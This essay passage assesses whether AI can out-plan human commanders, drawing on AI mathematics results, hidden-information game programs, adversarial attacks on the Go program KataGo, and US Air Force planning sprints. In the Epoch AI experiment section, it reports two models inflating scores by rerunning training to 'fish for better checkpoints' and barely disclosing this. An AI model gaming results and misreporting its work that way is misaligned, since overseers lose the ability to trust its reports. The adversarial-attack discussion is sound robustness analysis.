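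HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could use it against the scheme, but nobody knew whether finding one efficiently was possible. Two of the model's agents considered the idea. One soon rejected it as infeasible, but the other made it work.

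The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, it cuts the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million. The full attack takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). The larger versions are still impractical to break.

The most famous result came on 20 November, when Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the distribution of the prime numbers (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

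Volunteers checked the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they confirmed that the formal statement is really the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid. For the last step they used several separately written checking programs because, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*, a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others too. Some people had worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics, though Breitner had not seen one try it without being asked.

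Nobody yet understands the proof. Alpöge's attempt to turn it into ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes Alpöge calling the result an "unreadable travesty of slop". The proof is therefore the best example so far of an answer that people cannot follow. They have had only weeks to try, so we don't know whether they will be unable to follow it "even afterwards".

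People can be sure a proof is correct without understanding it, and they can read a proof that turns out to be wrong. On the day Alpöge released the Lean code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted another draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, 940 pages long, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after it was posted, several people had reported problems they found in it using AI models, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

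A readable explanation may also have little to do with the answer it comes with. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with both a Lean proof and a written one. Torres reports that three mathematicians analysed the two proofs and found that they do not correspond. The Lean proof is still valid, but the written one does not explain how it works.

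People helped with all of these results. Alpöge guided Claude for months on the Riemann hypothesis, and somebody had to suggest the Jacobian conjecture. The results are therefore better evidence of what experts can achieve with AI than of what AI would do alone.

### A clear question and an answer others can check

In each of these cases, everyone agreed beforehand what would count as success, and other people could check an answer without trusting whoever had found it. The agents working on HAWK could try any number of bad ideas, because these did no harm and a single good one was enough. But a brigade that loses half its boats in the river cannot undo the attempt and start again. An enemy who notices boats arriving will also move his guns, whereas a lattice stays the same while someone studies it.

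Some military problems have these features, such as breaking a cipher or finding a flaw in the software of a captured radar. There is good reason to expect AI to solve problems of this kind that people have failed to solve.

Checking a solution can be much harder than finding it, even in cryptography. In a second project, Claude Mythos Preview improved an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The attack works on a weakened version with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten, and is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. But nobody can run it, because an attacker would first have to obtain the encryption of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. The model found the attack in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A battle plan is more like this attack than the one on HAWK, because the staff cannot run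 the plan first to see if it works.

AI has done much worse on more open-ended problems. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to invent a new way of improving an AI model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

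Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. Correcting for the slowdown reduced the figure to 15%. The method also seemed to be a copy of older ones. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement, although it had disproved the Jacobian conjecture.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and taking advantage of random variation in the scores. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its write-up mentioned them only in passing. This wouldn't work in mathematics, where a false counterexample stays false however often someone recalculates it. But when scores are noisy, running a worthless method ten times and reporting only the best run makes it look better than it is by about one and a half standard deviations on average. Planning software judged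 by simulated battles could look better than it is for the same reason.

This was only one task, and it compared the models with a human method that the researchers chose because it had worked. Most human attempts to invent such methods presumably fail too. Owen and Bye also stress how fast the models are improving. But newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still did not match its results, which suggests that having the right idea was only part of the difficulty.

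### Puzzles and mysteries

Pfaff takes a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King and applies it to command. A puzzle has a right answer, which people can get closer to with more data and computing power, whereas a mystery has no right answer that anyone could know in advance, whatever data they had.

Routing aircraft is close to a puzzle. Suppose 40 transport planes have to supply six airfields, and the staff know each plane's range and load. The schedule with the fewest flying hours may be hard to find, but anyone can check whether a proposed schedule delivers everything and whether it takes fewer hours than another. Routing is not quite a puzzle, because the enemy may bomb an airfield and somebody has to decide which unit gets its ammunition first.

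An enemy's purpose is a mystery. Three enemy brigades gathering opposite the bridge may be preparing to attack, or trying to frighten a government into negotiating. A spy might learn what their commander intends tonight, but nobody can learn what the commander will want after the first day's losses, because that depends partly on what both sides do in the meantime.

Probasco and colleagues sort the proposed military uses of AI into awareness, planning and prediction. Prediction includes forecasting when equipment will need maintenance and whether a course of action will succeed. Engine wear follows physical laws and involves no opponent who may try to deceive the forecaster, as an enemy may in war. Even the weather, which also follows physical laws and which people have measured for a long time, is reliably predictable only about a week ahead.

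They conclude from this uncertainty that people must still exercise judgement in battle. There may be good reasons for that, but uncertainty alone is not one, because it limits people as well. In rock, paper, scissors, nobody can know an opponent's next move, but a program that had studied the opponent's habits might win more often than any person could. If the opponent chose at random, neither the program nor a person would do better than chance. So AI could still be superhuman at handling mysteries by doing better on average, but nobody could prove it by checking one answer, as people did with the Jacobian conjecture.

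For the same reason, a single battle is poor evidence. Suppose the boats have a 60% chance of taking the bridge and the road attack has a 40% chance. The boats are the right choice, but they will still fail 40% of the time. If the two chances are independent, 16% of the time the boats will fail where the road attack would have succeeded, and critics would blame the commander or the software even though the boats were the better plan.

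### Testing whether AI is "better than the best"

Hill and Gerras do not specify how to run the simulated battles in which AI would have to meet this standard, but a convincing set of them would need at least these features:

1. **Strong opponents.** Chess players have ratings and generals do not, so the organisers would have to choose staffs that had already beaten many others in similar exercises. The staffs should have the maps, databases and ordinary software they would use in war.
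2. **Equal information and time.** Both sides get the same reports and the same hours to plan, and they swap forces between games so that neither always has the easier task. The organisers can then repeat some games with only ten minutes for planning. A machine that wins just those games is faster than the staff but not better.
3. **Blind grading.** If judges score the plans, somebody should first put them all into the same format, since software often has a recognisable style. After the Epoch AI experiment, it would also be wise not to show the judges a planner's own account of its success.
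4. **Unseen scenarios.** Famous battles are unsuitable because the model has probably read about them. The terrain and the enemy should also be unfamiliar. Probasco and colleagues warn that AI systems often fail in settings unlike those they trained on, and give the example of a program that learns to spot flooded buildings in Houston and then has to do it in Germany.
5. **An adapting enemy.** The opponents should be able to study the machine's earlier games, set traps and feed it false reports. If it wins ten games and then keeps losing once they know its habits, an army should not want it in charge of a war.
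6. **Enough trials.** A few wins could be luck.

The number of trials depends on how large an advantage the organisers want to detect. Suppose every game has a winner, so a machine exactly as good as the staffs would win half of them. To distinguish a true win rate *p* from 50%, the organisers need roughly this many independent games:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (*p* − 0.5)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where there is none to 5%, counting errors in either direction. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a 55% win rate from 50% takes about 780 games, a 60% rate takes about 195, and an 80% rate takes only about 20. Winning 12 games out of 20 would prove very little, because an evenly matched machine would do at least as well about a quarter of the time.

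The same contests could provide evidence for the stronger claims. If every human staff had failed to take a particular bridge, and the machine then took it repeatedly from defenders who were trying to learn its methods, it would have solved a problem that people had failed to solve. If experts studied the recordings for a year and still could not explain why the plan worked, the machine would also have produced an answer beyond their understanding.

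If each exercise lasted a week, a programme of 780 would take 15 years. The games also have to be independent, because 100 replays of one river crossing by the same officers provide far less evidence than 100 separate games. Simulated opponents would save time, but then the machine would have beaten another program instead of the best people, perhaps by exploiting a flaw in the simulator. Commercial and board games avoid many of these problems because they are quick, have agreed winners and attract experts who have played them for years.

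## Evidence from strategy games

People who expect AI to find strategies no general would think of often have the board game Go in mind. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, which AlphaGo won, it played somewhere professionals would hardly have considered, and commentators at first thought the move might be a mistake. AlphaGo had calculated the chance of a human choosing it at about 1 in 10,000.

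AlphaGo learned first from records of human games and then through self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself and shifts towards the decisions that led to wins. Wood and colleagues explain that this attracts armed forces because self-play can find strategies that people might never consider, if only for lack of time to play millions of games. They describe simulations in which one AI attacks with a swarm of drones while another tries to improve the air defences.

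Move 37 is good evidence that a machine can find a winning move that experts would miss, though professionals were able to study it and learn from it. But Go players can see the whole board, and a commander usually can't see the whole battlefield. A later DeepMind program, AlphaStar, played StarCraft II, a video game of armies and economies in which most of the map is hidden. By 2019 it ranked above 99.8% of active players but did not surpass the best.

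### Games with hidden information

Hidden information makes a game harder. In chess, the best move depends only on the position, but when pieces are hidden, it also depends on what the opponent thinks you have. If a player attacks only with strong pieces, opponents soon learn to retreat, so it helps to attack with weak ones now and then. Programs for such games therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own. These strategies usually involve some randomness, because an opponent can exploit a predictable player.

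For years, hidden information looked like a serious barrier for game-playing AI. DeepMind (2022) built a program for Stratego, a board game of concealed armies, but it did not surpass the best human players despite millions of dollars' worth of computing. Since then, three small teams have produced superhuman programs for games with hidden information.

In **Fog of War chess**, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. A player whose pawn is blocked knows that it is blocked, but not by what. There is no check, and a player wins by capturing the king, which can move into an attack its owner couldn't see. The number of positions that are possible given what a player knows can go from hundreds to millions and back within a few moves.

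The program Obscuro, which Zhang and Sandholm (2026) describe in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, works as follows on each turn:

1. It updates a list of every position consistent with its observations so far, usually no more than a million.
2. It picks a few hundred of these at random and builds a tree of how the game might continue.
3. It calculates an approximate equilibrium for that tree.
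4. It extends the most relevant branches, using the ordinary chess engine Stockfish to judge the new positions, and recalculates until its time runs out.
5. It plays the best move, or picks at random among two or three good ones when that seems safe.

Obscuro's main shortcut is to leave long chains of "I think that you think that I think" out of its game tree. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that this is not always sound in theory. Obscuro still won 97 of 100 completed games against people of varying skill, then beat the top-ranked player 16–4, running on consumer hardware. That player had a night to study the first ten games before the second day of the match.

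Obscuro gets much of its strength from using Stockfish to evaluate chess positions. A version that instead only counted pieces and visible squares lost heavily to the full one. No comparable engine exists for evaluating positions in a war.

**Stratego** is closer to a battle. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, which allows more than 10³³ possible arrangements, and tries to capture the other's flag. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and the higher rank usually wins. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2026), Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues present Ataraxos, which learned the game from nothing. It combines three parts:

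- **Self-play.** One network learned to arrange the pieces and another to move them, over 163 million games. Sokota and colleagues let the networks change quickly and kept their play very random at first, then gradually reduced both, which stopped the program from going round in circles or settling too early on a predictable style.
- **Guessing.** A further network studied games that the finished networks played against themselves, where the truth about every piece was on record, and learned to estimate what an opponent's hidden pieces are.
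- **Search.** Before each move, Ataraxos generates likely versions of the hidden pieces, plays out its options against them up to 40 moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and favours the ones that turn out well. This took about 1.26 seconds a move.

Training Ataraxos took 16 high-end graphics processors for a week, plus four for four days, and cost a few thousand dollars. It then played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history. Ataraxos won 15, lost one and drew four. Niemeijer had time to look for weaknesses, knew that it would not adapt to his play, and was offered a cash bonus for every win.

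**Generals.io** is an online game in which less is hidden at the start but players have much less time to think. Two players each start with a "general" on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares, and each must find and capture the other's. Armies grow over time, and they grow faster for the player who holds more land. Players see only their own squares and the ones next to them, and both move every half second. They commonly attack in one place to draw defenders away from another.

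*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained almost entirely through self-play. The program had no human games to copy and received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Beginners who start far apart rarely find each other's general, so the first training games placed the generals two to six steps apart, and later games increased this to the full distance. To save time, the program learned only from the quarter of its decisions whose results differed most from its predictions. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it could play on a laptop without any search.

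The program came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public server. It also seems to infer where a hidden general is. One part of its network tends to concentrate on the area most likely to contain the general. When the armies had met but the general was still out of sight, this part picked the right one of 64 areas 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for random guessing. Straka and colleagues don't claim that it determines the program's moves.

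### How much the scores prove

The Generals.io program beat the two strongest human players by 189–67 and 32–18. The second score is a win rate of 64%, and the usual 95% interval for a win rate *p* over *n* games is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For 50 games, this gives 64% ± 13 points. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for short matches, puts the true rate between about 50% and 76%, so the program may have been only slightly better than that opponent. The longer match leaves little doubt that the program was better. The table applies the Wilson interval to all four matches and counts each draw as half a win.

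| Match | Score for the program | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog of War chess, top-ranked player | 16–4 | 80% | 58–92% |
| Stratego, Pim Niemeijer | 15–1, 4 draws | 85% | 64–95% |
| Generals.io, the player many regard as the best ever | 189–67 | 74% | 68–79% |
| Generals.io, the other top player | 32–18 | 64% | 50–76% |

These intervals treat the games as independent, but people learn from one game to the next. Some of the advantage in Generals.io could come from speed, because a game with two moves a second favours fast players. Speed is a less plausible explanation in Stratego, where players have a 15-minute reserve and three free seconds for every move.

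Together, the results show that machines can bluff, conceal their strength and plan over hundreds of moves better than the best people in games like these. People who say that command must stay human can therefore no longer argue that machines cannot do these things. Such a program is also cheap enough for a small country or a company to train.

Eugene Vinitsky, who worked on Ataraxos, points out in MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* that hidden information also pervades military operations. This removes one objection to learning about war from games, but several others remain.

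### What the games leave out

The rules of a game list everything a player can do. In Generals.io, each square has nine options: pass, or send either half of its units or all but one of them in one of four directions. A program trained by self-play can find surprising uses for those options but cannot add a tenth. Similarly, if the designer of a river-crossing simulation left out an undefended ford, a program trained in it would not learn to cross there, however many games it played, while a captain at the real river might notice that the water was shallow.

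New weapons pose a harder version of the same problem because they change the rules during the war. On two event weekends, the Generals.io server added lookouts and tunnels to its maps, and Straka and colleagues excluded those games when they checked their simulator. If an enemy introduces a new drone, an army might retrain its program in a week, which would partly solve the problem. But someone would first have to program the drone's range, speed and weaknesses into the simulator, when the army knows least about them.

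The players also agree on what winning means. Ataraxos can sacrifice 38 of its 40 pieces to capture the flag, and the result counts the same as a win without losses. A brigade commander who lost that share of the brigade taking a bridge would have failed, even if the division got across. Engineers could subtract points for casualties, but someone would have to choose how many points to subtract, just as someone has to set the weights in a decision matrix.

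Perhaps the largest difference is the simulator. Straka and colleagues' version of Generals.io runs up to about 43 million turns a second on one graphics processor, or roughly 58,000 games of typical length, when the players move at random. They tested it by replaying 10,000 real games, and it matched the original on every square of every turn. No army can test a simulation of war this way, because there are few wars to replay and their records are incomplete and disputed. Real exercises can't replace a simulator either, because at one a week, an army would need about three million years to match the number of games Ataraxos played in training.

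A program that trains in an inaccurate simulator will also tend to favour plans that the simulator overrates. Suppose 100 plans each have a 50% chance of taking the bridge, and the simulator's estimates are typically off by five percentage points in either direction. The plan that looks best will appear to have about a 62% or 63% chance, although it is no better than the others. Running the simulator more often would not help, because the error is built into it. Sokota and colleagues conclude that their methods bring practical AI within reach only for problems with "fast, accurate simulators".

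Some military problems have clear rules and outcomes, as strategy games do. In 2020, a program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated gun duels at the AlphaDogfight Trials, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The physics of flight is well understood, a duel is short, and the winner is clear. The simulator also gave the program its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft would have to find with its own sensors.

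Researchers have begun to use similar methods in simulations of larger operations. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) cites work that applies self-improving programs to Command: Modern Operations, a commercial wargame with a professional edition. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (Black and Darken, 2025) combines learned agents with scripted ones that follow human-written rules. Such simulations resemble war more than Stratego does, but the strongest public evidence of machines beating human champions still comes from recreational games. A victory in a professional simulation would also need evidence that the simulator accurately represents whatever the winning plan depended on.

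Stratego also leaves out politics. One player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so an equilibrium strategy guarantees an average result no worse than a known level against any opponent. That guarantee disappears when there are more than two sides or when the sides share an interest, such as avoiding a nuclear war. The methods behind Ataraxos also work beyond one-on-one games. They produced the best results so far in Hanabi, a card game of pure cooperation, and beat the leading programs at *dou dizhu*, in which two players team up against a third. But the rules of those games decide who is on whose side, while in war a neutral country can let an army cross its territory and then change its mind.

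Finally, games usually begin with equal forces, unlike most wars. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, by two games to one. Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin also had far more time, with five hours a game against KataGo's 20 seconds a move. After losing the first game, Shin won the second by settling large areas of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up, and won the third by 11.5 points, as 권 (2026) reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*.

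Shin would very probably have lost an even game. But the match shows that a better player can lose to a good one with a moderate material advantage, especially if the weaker player keeps the game simple. An army with better planning software could lose in the same way to an enemy with more guns.

### Beating a superhuman program with bad play

Shin beat KataGo by playing well, but other opponents have beaten it with poor play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to defeat KataGo. Each program played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own side of those games, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

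The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo did little or no searching, and Wang and colleagues blocked it with a simple rule. They then trained a second attacker against the repaired version, and it found a much more serious weakness. The second attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save, and loses the whole ring at once.

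An AI program trained to beat the Go program KataGo won more than 97% of its games against it when KataGo played at superhuman strength. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions before every move. Yet it loses to human amateurs, because it is not good at Go in general. Human experts can learn its strategy and use it without a computer. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the strategy also works against other leading programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

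KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions of this kind. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two others:

| Defence | What happened |
|---|---|
| Practise the known trap in self-play | The original attacker stopped winning, but a new one that made a larger ring beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched very deeply |
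| Train attacker and defender in turn, for nine rounds | The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new one beat it in 81% of games at moderate search, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power |
| Replace the type of neural network | The new program, just short of superhuman, fell for the same trap |

The defences helped somewhat. The attackers needed more training against a defender that searched more deeply, and their win rates fell. But the problem remains, and *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) lists these exploits among the imperfections of superhuman agents.

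Self-play seems a likely cause. In an idealised form, it leads to an equilibrium that nobody can exploit, but a real program trains only on the positions that its own style of play produces. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness through Go*, explains that these rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn them well. A program can also become extremely strong without learning them. For example, if it wins 99% of ordinary games but only 3% of games with the trap, and the trap comes up once in 10,000 games, its overall win rate is still 98.99%. But an opponent who knows about the trap will set it every time, and the program will then win only 3% of its games.

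So the average measures strength against opponents who are not looking for that particular flaw. An enemy in war will look for such flaws, and can exploit one without being better at war than the software, just as the attacker did not have to be good at Go. For example, if planning software always sends reserves towards the largest concentration of radio signals, the enemy can leave a truck full of transmitters in a wood and attack somewhere else.

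Wang and colleagues had advantages that an enemy would probably lack. They could consult a copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and it never changed. An enemy would probably have no copy of a headquarters' software and could not fight thousands of practice battles against it. But an enemy might still get a copy, since spies steal software, armies capture drones, and several countries may build on the same commercial models. An enemy might not even need one, since the Go attack also worked on programs it had never trained against. Niemeijer had 20 games to look for a flaw in Ataraxos, and he won only one. That is encouraging, but 20 games are very few compared with the practice Wang and colleagues' attackers had.

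Human commanders also have predictable habits, which enemies have always tried to exploit, but officers vary, and one who has fallen for a trick can warn the others in a sentence. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily teach even novices to defend against the ring, while KataGo kept losing to new versions of the attack after training on many examples. If an army ran the same program in 50 headquarters, all 50 would have the same weakness.

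An army should train attackers against its own software before an enemy does. This would find some weaknesses, but failing to find more would not prove that none were left. In Go, another weakness remained even after nine rounds of repair.

A human supervisor might help here, even one much weaker than the program, because a decent amateur watching KataGo would have seen that its stones were being surrounded. But the same amateur would probably have overruled AlphaGo's move 37.

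## Evidence from planning experiments and wargames

Planning experiments are closer to a headquarters' work than Go or Stratego are, because officers and software face the same military problem with the same forces. Their weakness is that nobody carries out the plans, so the score is a judge's opinion of whether they would have worked, whereas a game ends with a winner.

The best-known series of planning experiments is the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies and military programmers spend up to two weeks in Las Vegas building planning software, while air battle managers, who direct aircraft in combat, try it in a simulated war. The Air Force has divided battle management into separate decisions, and each sprint in 2025 covered one.

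The DASH-1 experiment, in April 2025, dealt with decisions about what to do with something on the battlefield, such as whether to attack, rescue or resupply it. Henley (2025) reported in an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, that crews decided about seven times faster with the software than without it. After a week of coding, the software also produced three times as many valid answers as people did alone, with about the same error rate.

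The crews always worked first without the software and then with it, on similar scenarios. Practice may therefore explain some of the improvement, though people rarely become seven times faster in two weeks through practice alone.

### Thousands of options

The DASH-2 experiment, in July 2025, tested software for matching weapons to targets. The software answered in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as people working without it, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour. The department said the software was as accurate as people.

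People took about 16 minutes to write three courses of action, while the software wrote ten in about eight seconds, or about 400 times faster per plan. But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as using the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

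Both descriptions can be true, because software that makes mistakes at the same rate as people will make far more of them if it writes 30 times as many plans. Six thousand options for 20 problems is 300 per problem, and one of the programs gave valid recommendations only 70% of the time. At that rate, 90 of the 300 would be unusable, and an officer who spent 30 seconds checking each option would need two and a half hours to find them all.

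In practice, the officer would look at only the first few options, so it matters more whether the software ranks the good ones first. The department gives no figures on that, but it says one change to the algorithm would have raised the 70% to over 90%. The engineers presumably identified the change after seeing which answers were wrong. If so, only testing it on new problems could show how much it helps.

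### The 97% result

In September 2025, DASH-3 moved on to full courses of action, including the refuelling, jamming and intelligence that an attack needs. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had an hour to solve problems such as planning an airstrike, finding new bases for aircraft whose airfield had been damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship.

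Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the best program's plans were "viable and tactically valid" 97% of the time, and that the software could produce a plan in under a minute. People typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans met that standard. This is the strongest published result in favour of AI planners. The colonel in charge, John Ohlund, volunteered most of the reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*.

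The organisers chose problems outside the human crews' normal training, which was mostly in air operations. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Others were much more senior, as Ohlund told SIGNAL Media in *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. The crews also worked without their usual networks and data, which are classified. The Air Force used unclassified imitations so that companies would not have to wait months for security approval.

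Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including the commander's intent and spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. Under time pressure, people forgot or misremembered some of this information, while the computer, according to Ohlund, does not forget.

The winning company had also done a lot of work beforehand to standardise the data, adjust the spreadsheets and translate the written guidance into a form its program could use. The "under a minute" figure excludes that work. If staff had to repeat it whenever new orders or a new type of missile arrived, planning would take much longer. An army could avoid some of the delay by keeping its data in order in peacetime, but not for an enemy weapon it had never seen.

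Picking the best of the six companies' programs after the test could exaggerate their advantage, because the top score may be partly luck. If all six were equally good, 85% of their plans really worked, and the judges looked at 20 plans from each, the top program would score about 94% on average. Picking the winner would then add about nine points, far fewer than the 49 that separated the best program from the people. A more serious problem is that Henley gives no score for the best human crew, which could have been far above 48%.

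Henley also does not report who judged the plans, or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. "Viable" is a low bar, since a clumsy frontal attack and a brilliant one could both pass. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced airfield closures and delays by hand. Claude's example of a subtle error in DASH-2 involved weather, so DASH-3 was a poor test of whether the developers had fixed that kind of mistake.

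Finally, writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps that the Air Force lists for producing a plan it could execute. If software did every step correctly 97% of the time, its errors were independent and nobody caught them, then the whole chain would be correct this often:

0.97¹³ ≈ 67%

Officers would catch some errors, so the real figure might well be better. Still, a third of plans would contain an error even though each step looked nearly perfect. Ohlund said none of the six tools was ready for operational use.

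Most of these caveats explain why the people did badly, and they cast less doubt on the software's score. Once someone had prepared the files, a program turned 20 pages of unfamiliar instructions into workable plans almost every time. That is useful because officers in war also face unfamiliar problems and have too much to read. If a commander receives three plans and each has an independent 48% chance of being workable, all three will be workable only 11% of the time, compared with 91% if each has a 97% chance.

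DASH-3 is therefore good evidence that software can plan faster than people and use more information than they can remember. On these problems, the software also wrote better plans than the people in the room. It is unknown whether it would beat an experienced staff that had the same tidy files. Henley gives separate scores for software and people but none for the two together, so it is also unknown how well people did when they worked with the winning program. Testing the "humans with AI" argument would require that combined score.

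### The 2026 sprints

In May 2026, the Air Force began linking the three decisions from the 2025 experiments in its Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint, or MASH. One program recommended an action, another chose the weapon or other means, and a third added the supporting forces. The three programs in each test came from different teams, and an "orchestrator" built by the Air Force's research laboratory passed data between them.

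The best figure so far comes from one participant, Captain Adam Sochia, in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. Sochia's team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and a week later it could do five or six in that time with the software. Here too, the team had a week to practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that the analysis was unfinished but that early trends showed much faster decisions. There was no figure for how many of the plans would have worked, which would be the most useful thing to know about three linked programs.

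The Air Force ran another DASH in July, with a crew led by a US Space Force officer. Henley's official report, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, appeared in September. It gives no results for speed or accuracy, but it describes scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed partway through. Ohlund said that future experiments would give crews ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, where they must weigh trade-offs and take the initiative. Such problems would be closer to what a commander does, but the answers would be much harder to mark as valid or invalid.

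### A bad first draft

A language model did worse at the U.S. Army War College. Wilcox and Metcalf describe two exercises from July 2025 that both used Donovan, a Scale AI product running OpenAI's GPT-4o.

On 18 July, officers on a course for army staffs played a wargame set in the Pacific. Because of earlier experiments, the organisers had discouraged the team from using AI at the start. As soon as the rules allowed, the team asked the AI system Donovan for a solution. Its plan looked sound but required resources the team did not have.

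The players took half an hour to notice. Even then, one of them objected, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf attribute the delay to anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first proposal they see, and to automation bias. They say the delay nearly made the team lose the game.

The model made the mistake and the people eventually caught it, which is a point in favour of human planners. But the software had not made the team reliably better, and the people were slow to do the checking they were supposed to contribute. People also anchor on each other's first drafts, so it is hard to say how much of the problem came from the machine without knowing how a team reacts when a confident colonel presents the same flawed plan.

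In the exercise on 1 July, army strategists had to propose a US policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than the model's first recommendation. Taiwan came up in neither the discussion nor the model's output, although a crisis with China could easily involve it. The lead facilitator said students had been leaving Taiwan out ever since it became less prominent in the news.

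Wilcox and Metcalf take this as a sign that the model cannot do abduction. But the students also missed Taiwan, which neither the scenario nor their papers mentioned, so they did no better than the model. The episode is evidence against the hope that software will catch what its users overlook. A team that checks its work with a model may feel more confident in that work even when both have missed the same gap.

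These anecdotes come from two exercises with no comparison group, so they cannot show how often any of this happens. GPT-4o was more than a year old by then, and far stronger models have come out since. A newer model might well have checked the resources or thought of Taiwan. Better models are less likely to change the players' deference, since people check software less when it is reliable.

### Language models in crisis games

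Other researchers have put language models in charge of a government during a simulated crisis. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), the largest comparison with human experts, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or academic research and divided them into 48 teams. The teams advised an American president during a confrontation near Taiwan, where a US aircraft carrier and its escorts faced many small Chinese militia boats.

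In the first move, each team set rules for when the ships could fire and whether they could use a new AI-enabled weapon. By the second move, the weapon had misfired and killed or injured people on the Chinese boats, and the team had to respond to China's reaction. Teams could choose from 21 actions across the two moves. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played the same game, writing the discussion for a team of six and then giving the team's decision.

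Lamparth and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. With 48 human teams, the researchers could have missed moderate differences. The stronger models resembled the experts less, but this does not mean they decided worse, because the designers made sure that the game had no best answer.

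Some of the differences favoured restraint. All three models were more likely than people to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely than people to let the AI weapon choose targets. When Lamparth and colleagues added the president's priorities (to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order), GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese boats.

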